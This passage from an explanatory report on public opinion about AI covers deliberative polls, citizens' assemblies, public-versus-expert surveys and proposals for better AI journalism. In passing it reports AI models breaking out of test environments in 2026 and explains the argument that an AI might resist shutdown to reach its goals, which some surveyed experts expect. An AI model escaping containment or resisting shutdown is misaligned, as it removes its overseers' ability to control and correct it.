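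The one-sentence statement on extinction risk was news in May 2023 because its signatories included two of the field's three most celebrated researchers and the heads of its leading companies, so the idea could not be dismissed as the belief of a few cranks. Finding out how many of their colleagues agree would take a survey that samples researchers at random and lets them disagree. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio coordinated with more than a hundred contributors and published a week before the Paris summit, gave a somewhat better picture of expert opinion than the statements did, because it recorded where experts disagree. But it was hundreds of pages long, and the main news from the summit was that two countries had declined to sign a separate declaration.

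## What happens when members of the public join the discussion

Some organisers invite members of the public to take part in discussions of AI. They usually survey them before and after, so these events are among the few convenings whose effect on participants is measured directly.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people and invite some of them to an event. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups and choose questions together for experts who hold competing views. At the end they answer the survey again, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

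A citizens' panel, also called an assembly or jury, follows similar steps but is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations together and vote on them. A panel is better for finding out what people would propose if nobody had drafted the options for them, while a poll is better for measuring changes of opinion.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

The AI case with the fullest figures is a deliberative poll that Meta held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. They met by video in groups of about ten. Software ran the discussions, prompting quiet members to speak and moving each group through 38 proposals. An advisory committee checked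 the briefing and provided many of the experts.

Participants also took a five-question quiz about chatbots before and after the event. The table shows the average share of correct answers, calculated from the results for each question.

| Country | Saw AI's impact as positive, before and after | Correct quiz answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78% → 82% | 30% → 34% |
| Germany | 56% → 61% | 36% → 48% |
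| Spain | 66% → 75% | 35% → 45% |
| United States | 50% → 54% | 41% → 50% |

Participants improved most on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up. The share of German participants who knew rose from 40 to 60 per cent, and the share of Americans from 34 to 50. But although the briefing contained every answer, only 24 per cent of Americans could say after the weekend what kind of data language models learn from. Correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell, which suggests that people were filling gaps in their knowledge more than correcting mistakes.

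Participants became more positive about AI while learning about its faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

A control group of 1,108 people, who had also expressed interest in the event, answered both surveys but received no briefing and did not attend. Some of their opinions changed anyway. On a scale from 0 to 10, German controls' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user fell from 3.5 to 3.0. Chang and colleagues therefore subtracted the controls' change from the participants' change, a method called difference in differences.

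They did this for 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant, compared with the seven or so expected by chance. Those 30 averaged 0.6 points, or 6 per cent of the scale, so a weekend of discussion moved these opinions about as much as a few minutes of reading did in the survey experiments.

The most consistent shift was about privacy. Compared with the controls, participants became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without the user's knowledge, by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain. In the same three countries, they became more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history.

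The German results are less convincing. Participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Five of the eight significant shifts were on those proposals, and all five narrowed the gap. Two groups that differ partly by chance tend to move closer together when polled again, even without any discussion.

Chang and colleagues applied the control comparison only to the proposals, not to the results in the table. Some of the rise in quiz scores could have come from taking the same quiz twice. The forum also ended three days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, so news about AI may have influenced some answers to the second survey. There were only two surveys, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

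### A panel in Belgium and an assembly in Switzerland

The Belgian foreign ministry brought together 60 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers avoided opening with a lecture because it would have imposed a framework on the discussion. Participants watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, wrote down their questions, and then heard experts answer them. They completed the same questionnaire at the start and the end.

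| Statement (1 = completely disagree, 5 = completely agree) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Trust among the Belgian panel rose by 30 per cent of the scale, three times the shift among people who read the Doomsday packet in Hou and colleagues' experiment. However, the panel had no control group, and its organisers accepted that the figures apply only to the people who took part.

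The panel's written recommendations sound much more anxious than its scores. They open with a member's poem that compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The members warn of lost pay, rising unemployment and less money for social security, and suggest a tax on robots. Perhaps they thought retraining and new taxes could deal with these problems, so AI no longer seemed a threat to employment as a whole. A journalist would probably have reported that the discussions had alarmed or reassured people, depending on whether the journalist had seen only the recommendations or only the questionnaire.

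A more recent assembly brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the 20 proposals they agreed on, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses. In an exit survey of 39 members, the average member reported a more favourable view of AI than at the start. The change was statistically significant, but the report does not give its size or mention a control group.

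### Why opinions of AI improved

Opinions of AI became more favourable in all three cases. The organisers' preferred explanation is that people grow less fearful once they know more. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said in the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the shift at Meta's forum "underscores the value of informed discussion" and was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI.

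Participants' own use of chatbots is another possible cause. Between the two surveys, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Someone who tries a chatbot for the first time and finds it useful may become more positive without being persuaded by any argument. A sponsor that makes chatbots would welcome that change.

An enjoyable event may also leave people with goodwill towards its subject. Participants in every country rated Meta's forum at least 8 out of 10, and the Belgian organisers provided meals, child care, and hotel rooms for people who lived far away. A control group that spent a weekend discussing another subject would help separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of being well looked after.

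The choice of subject probably matters most. Meta's forum covered whether chatbots should remember conversations, tell offensive jokes or take part in romantic relationships, but not whether companies should slow down or what to do about a model that deceives its makers. Good answers to the smaller questions may make AI as a whole seem manageable. The results therefore don't show that people who learned more about the risk of extinction would worry less about it.

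### Sponsors and briefings

Companies have paid for enough of these events that there is a paper devoted to them, which The Living Library summarises in *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*. In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in another Stanford forum, this time on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to those if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it.

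According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that people should use agents. Participants could object to a particular use, but neither question covered whether companies should hold the technology back. The forum also gave the companies results they could quote. Joelle Pineau of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas".

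Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance. The Collective Intelligence Project was also advising the group of companies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. A reviewer with no role in the project would have been a stronger safeguard, though the overlap doesn't show that the briefing was slanted. The 2023 forum remains more useful for measured changes in opinion, because neither Stanford's nor Meta's summary includes how far opinions moved.

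Events without company money can have conflicts of interest too. EPFL's AI centre organised the Swiss assembly and jointly funded it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, gave the introductory talk. The assembly then recommended lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of an institution that should receive it.

The members may have reached that view without encouragement. In a survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject are unlikely to notice what the speakers left out, so they can judge only the neutrality of what they hear.

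In the earlier Swiss survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than for job losses. The assembly did not include this concern among its five priorities, although the preamble to its proposals calls for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. The introductory talk covered AI's history, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Members may have concentrated on subjects the speakers had explained, or on problems that Switzerland could solve.

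The Belgian panel shows that a company's presence does not dictate the result. A Microsoft employee sat on the seven-member oversight committee, and the organisers list two more among the speakers and advisers. The panel still warned that a few mostly non-European companies held too much power over AI, and called their monopolies a danger to democracy.

### Who accepts the invitation

Random selection does not produce a random group if most people decline. For Meta's forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. A third were interested, and 1,545 took part, about 9 per cent of those interviewed. The participants also came from YouGov's panels, whose members had already volunteered to answer surveys. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, and concluded that they applied to each country's general population. That conclusion is too strong, because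 participants may have been more interested in AI than other people of the same age, gender and education, and the weighting cannot correct for that.

The control group only partly solves this problem. Its members had expressed the same interest, but 74 per cent of them completed the second survey, while only 39 per cent of those invited to the forum took part. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a form, so the participants may have been unusually open to persuasion.

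EPFL published unusually detailed figures on who dropped out at each stage. It sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. The questionnaire drew 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents were willing to attend for four days. Of those 177, 49 per cent had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of all respondents, and 7 per cent placed themselves on the right of the political scale, compared with 11 per cent of all respondents. The organisers then drew 40 members in a weighted lottery, which lowered the share with a university-level education to 38 per cent and raised the share on the right to 8 per cent.

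The lottery could balance only the traits that people had reported on the questionnaire. It could not correct for the roughly 6,300 people who never replied, some of whom, EPFL suspected, felt they knew too little about AI. It would be most useful to know how those people react to a good briefing. The Belgian organisers did better at keeping people who had agreed to come. They telephoned every member beforehand, all 60 arrived, and only three left before the end.

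### Who hears the result

At Meta's forum, the number of American participants with favourable views of AI rose by about 18 out of 393. Such an event can influence national opinion only if others hear about it, and journalists have shown little interest. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but "very few journalists showed up", so they relied mainly on a press release, their own videos and social media, some online interviews, and commissioned content creators. The members wrote in their report that the Belgian media's limited interest surprised them, given the media's responsibility to inform the public.

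Journalists had ordinary reasons to stay away from the panel. It had no famous speaker, dispute or investment to report, and a recommendation such as "Leave no one behind" is hard to turn into a headline. A more specific demand is easier to report. When a jury of 24 Irish citizens called for stronger rules on AI in health care, The Irish Times covered it under the headline *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

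There seems to be no published count of press coverage of the Swiss assembly or the Stanford forums. Their organisers publicised them on their own websites. For example, EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* is a news item named after one of the Swiss assembly's slogans. People who already follow a university or a technology company are the most likely to see such pages.

In Snohomish County, Washington, press coverage helped bring about a public meeting on AI. The radio station KNKX reported in August 2025 that some local governments in the state were using AI without clear policies. The county then took up the question and convened 40 randomly selected residents, who approved 35 recommendations over three weekends, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The station could have this effect without persuading a large audience, because only a few county officials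 needed to respond.

Even a well-timed deliberation may have little influence on lawmakers. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on Colorado's law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care. Its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, gives a sample of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how the state replaced the law with a narrower one the following year. It is unknown whether legislators considered the poll, but a sample of 52 has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, which would have made the Colorado figures easy to dismiss.

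Some advocates want to give deliberation a more prominent role. About two weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI, run for now by Connected by Data, wants to make such assemblies part of international AI governance. If governments had to answer an assembly's proposals in public, reporters would have a timely event and a possible conflict to write about, which they didn't have with the Belgian panel.

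### Participants and readers of conference news

Members of Snohomish County's assembly each spent about 25 hours on it, more than 1,000 hours in total, while someone reading an article about Bill Gates's warning of weekly cyberattacks spends a few minutes. Participants in a deliberative poll can also question experts about their forecasts and hear other experts dispute them, which the article's reader cannot do. At Meta's forum, participants were measurably better informed afterwards.

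Participants also hear from a wider range of people than many conference audiences do. The Belgian panel's speakers and advisers came from universities, hospitals, companies and government, whereas Axios's Washington summit had no academics on its programme. But people who read conference news may learn about dangers that aren't on a panel's agenda. Gates's article raised the possibility of large-scale attacks, while participants in Meta's forum could have spent the whole weekend there without discussing such an attack.

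Conference coverage can make readers aware of more dangers, while a deliberative event can give participants a better understanding of fewer subjects. No published study seems to have given both groups the same quiz. A fair quiz would have to cover more than chatbots, including, for example, what happened when AI models broke out of their test environments, because questions based only on a forum's briefing would favour the people who had read it.

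## How far public beliefs match expert views

Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so researchers often compare the public's estimates with those of experts instead of checking them against a correct answer. The comparison is useful as long as nobody treats every gap between the two groups as public ignorance.

### Where experts and the public agree

In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked U.S. adults and AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. The experts had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences. Pew could weight the adults' answers to match the population, but there are no reliable figures on the makeup of AI experts as a whole,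 so the expert results describe only those who replied.

| Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
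| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to be good for how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Expect to benefit personally | 24% | 76% |

The public and experts agreed most about AI's existing faults and the need for oversight. About six in ten adults and 56 per cent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. People who write the technical papers want regulation at about the same rate as the public, so public support for it is hard to dismiss as the product of frightening headlines.

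Experts and the public disagreed most about whether AI will turn out well, and part of that gap has nothing to do with knowledge. An AI researcher who expects to benefit personally is probably right, and a cashier who expects to be harmed may be right too. About three-quarters of both experts and the public thought AI would reduce the number of cashiers' jobs, but 62 per cent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota driver who told the Associated Press he feared for his job, was closer to the experts' view than to that of most Americans.

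The experts were also divided. Sixty-three per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women thought AI would be good for the country, so the women were closer to the public than to their male colleagues. About three-quarters of the sample must have been men for the overall expert figure to be 56 per cent. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 per cent.

The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* comes from a survey question about how people do their jobs. The same survey could also have supported the headline "Experts and public agree AI needs stricter rules". The article also describes a separate comparison of expectations for 2035, in which 53 per cent of adults and 36 per cent of experts thought AI would harm people's ability to reflect on their own thinking.

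Other polls also show that this worry is widespread. In Anthropic (2026), a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 56 per cent feared becoming mentally dependent on AI, the second most common fear after job losses (64 per cent). In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. They also noted that Americans shared some core concerns of the technologists and scholars they had consulted earlier in the year.

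### How public opinion has moved

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out. Pew is an exception, having asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) adds results from a late June 2026 survey. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

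| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Public concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and has barely changed since. Shen found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles combining AI with words for risk kept growing until 2025, which suggests that the amount of such coverage doesn't by itself drive concern. Overall concern stayed flat because young adults became more worried while people aged 50 to 64 became less worried, and a theory of media influence would have to explain both changes.

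The belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years did spread, from 64 per cent of adults in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. This increase is well outside sampling error, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the later survey. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

Tangermann (2026) wrote in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, on the technology site Futurism, that scepticism about AI was "skyrocketing" and that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. The article compared 2026 with 2021 and left out the years between, when the rise had stopped. Pew's question is about concern and excitement, not trust, and its results don't show that the people who saw the most of AI were the ones who changed their minds.

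Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports more change in opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent. Most people (52 per cent) said it did equal amounts of harm and good. The inclusion of that option probably helps explain why Gallup's figure for harm is much lower than Quinnipiac's. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year, and from 30 to 20 per cent among adults under 30. The share expecting job losses rose in Gallup's polling too, from 73 to 79 per cent, although Gallup asked about the next ten years and Pew about the next twenty.

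Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent. But Gallup didn't test their knowledge, and Rutgers found that self-ratings are an unreliable guide to it. A growing number of people may have used a chatbot and learned what it is good for without learning how it works or who controls it.

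### Anthropic's staff and the public

Anthropic compared the public with its own employees, a much narrower group of specialists. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected that AI could do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

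The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So the groups seem to disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it will save, rather than about the effects those changes would have.

The survey methods probably make the public look slightly more optimistic than it is. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, 12 to 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. If that many did so on the Nobel question, only 31 to 34 per cent of all adults surveyed said they expected such a discovery. The adults came from an opt-in online panel. The 1,334 employees answered an internal poll with no "don't know" option, though they could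 skip questions.

Those employees came from every department, so some do not build models. All of them had chosen to work for a company that expects AI to transform the economy. Anthropic published the results ten days before it filed to sell shares, when insiders' high expectations could interest investors. The employees could still be right, as they see new models before anyone else does and may have good reasons for their forecasts that they cannot share.

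AI users' estimates of how much AI helps them deserve caution. Of the Anthropic staff who used AI at work, 59 per cent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of other American users. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people misjudged how much AI helped them.

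The public survey was repeated, so it has a baseline that the September polls on extinction lacked. The first round took place in August and the second from 17 to 24 September, just after Coxon's resignation dominated the news. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 per cent, the largest change on any question. Each round included thousands of people, so chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. Coxon's warnings about superintelligence may have contributed, as may other AI news that month, but the question measures how capable people think AI will be, not how much they fear it.

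### Why experts make a poor answer key

Expert opinion is not a good standard for judging public beliefs about catastrophic risk, because experts disagree with each other, have something to gain from their answers, and lack a strong forecasting record on the subject.

Experts disagree widely about the risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1 per cent. Field also cites a survey of thousands of researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 per cent saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. That figure would have helped readers of Evan Hubinger's similar estimate in September 2026 see that many researchers were seriously worried but most put the risk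 lower. Hubinger's claim was more extreme, however, because it was about everyone dying within a decade.

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A reporter could write an accurate headline from either figure, but the two headlines would give readers different ideas of what experts believe.

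Many of the experts did not know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (Field wrongly states in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of the term. That was the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

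The evidence for that explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only .23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. It may also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field then gave the experts short passages to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and their views hardly changed. A short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this stage, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics just need better information.

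About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They agreed much less than other respondents with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

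Experts' views on other subjects also vary with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. People at companies may know about precautions that outsiders cannot see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. Either way, a poll of experts can give a different result if it includes more people from industry.

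Forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed researchers' views of progress towards human-level AI, so many of them had not expected it. Businesses, by contrast, have overestimated AI's short-term effect on jobs. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of respondents to the consultancy's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but a year later only 14 per cent reported that it had. In 2026, 39 per cent expected cuts over the following year. Someone who doubted the 2025 forecast would have been more accurate than the businesses that made it.

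### What can count as understanding

A fair test of understanding should leave out the probability of catastrophe, so that people who are terrified of AI and people who are relaxed about it can get the same marks. It can cover what AI systems can do now, who is responsible for them, and what the main arguments are.

| Subject | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present abilities | Has any AI model broken out of a test environment and got into real computer systems? | Yes, at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
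| Responsibility | Who decided that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be released in October 2026? | OpenAI |
| Argument for worry | Why might an AI system resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it that aim? | Staying on would help it achieve almost any other goal |
| Argument against worry | Why do some experts expect AI to remain under control? | They think it will be a tool without goals of its own, which people can turn off |
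| State of opinion | Do AI experts agree about the risk of catastrophe? | No |

Survey questions about arguments should not depend on jargon. Half of the experts Field surveyed agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, although most of them didn't know the term for the idea behind it. Asking only whether they knew the term would have underestimated how many had thought about the idea.

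Questions about facts need precise wording as well. Most Americans believe that China is more advanced than the United States in AI development, according to Pew Research Center. That is wrong for the strongest publicly available models, which American companies make, but it might be defensible for factory robots. Gallup found that Americans still rate AI below people at tasks such as driving and giving medical advice, but whether they are right depends on which system they have in mind. The right answer can also change within months, so every answer key needs a date.

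Guessing inflates quiz scores. On a quiz of ten questions with four options each, someone who knows four answers and guesses the other six will get 5.5 right on average. Examiners can correct for this by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, which brings the expected score back to 4. They should also let people answer "don't know" without a penalty, because admitting uncertainty is often more accurate than picking a side, and Pew found the public more than twice as likely as experts to be unsure about AI's effect on the country.

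Meta's forum and Hou and colleagues' experiment both quizzed participants on material the organisers had supplied, so neither shows what people learn from news they choose themselves. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues examined people's own news use, but the outcome they reported was support for AI, not what people had learned.

To test whether business news improves people's understanding of AI, researchers could give a randomly chosen group a three-month newspaper subscription, then test everyone in the study on AI and on an unrelated subject. If the subscribers improved only on AI, the newspaper's AI coverage would be the likely cause. Comparing the quiz scores of existing readers and non-readers would be misleading, because people who already understand AI may be more likely to read about it.

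### Proposals for better reporting

Journalists discussed how to improve AI coverage at a Reuters Institute event on 17 March 2026. *Journalism.co.uk*'s report, *The AI stories we tell* (2026), describes a criticism by Joanna Kao, an editor at the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism. Kao said reporters often use "AI" as a catch-all without explaining which technology they mean or how it works. Readers then can't judge whether the technology suits the problem or who benefits from its use.

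In the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, for example, police relied on facial recognition software, which has little in common with a chatbot. Readers who see a headline that "AI" identified the wrong woman might trust ChatGPT less, which would be a poor inference, and would not know to ask whether their own police force uses such software. Reporters could name the type of system in a few words. Pollsters could do the same, since Pew's long-running question is about "artificial intelligence" in daily life, and two people who give the same answer may be thinking of different things.

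Kao also argued that mystique and jargon often serve powerful technology companies by keeping the details from outsiders. That is plausible, but vague language also has more ordinary causes. A general reporter with an hour to write may not know what kind of model a company used, and the company may not have disclosed it.

Hou and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing precise wording, and in it human-like language had little effect on readers' opinions. However, Kao's proposal is meant to improve understanding, and the experiment did not compare readers' understanding between versions or test whether naming a specific technology helps.

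Reporters could also disclose a source's interests. The case for this is strong because academics in AI news often have industry ties. Pew's 21-point difference between university and company experts suggests that disclosure would be useful, since an expert's employer helps predict their confidence in companies. But counting sources cannot show how readers would respond to disclosure. Some might discount everything a company employee says, even an admission against the company's interest like Saachi Jain's. An experiment should therefore include both accurate and misleading statements and measure whether disclosure helps readers tell them apart.

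Kao's question about who benefits raises questions about the data, workers and investors behind a product. Business reporters already cover investors closely, but they could more often explain whose writing or pictures a company used to train a model, who labelled the data and on what terms, and which jobs a customer expects the product to replace. This would help readers with the quiz's questions about responsibility, though it would teach them little about whether a model can escape its makers' control. It would also require publishers to report on their own licensing income.

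A news site could test these changes on its own readers. Focus Online let researchers compare different versions of the news in Germany. Another publisher could randomly show visitors either the usual version of an AI story or one that names the technology and discloses the sources' interests. It could then give both groups a five-question quiz a week later to see whether those who read the extra sentences had learned more.
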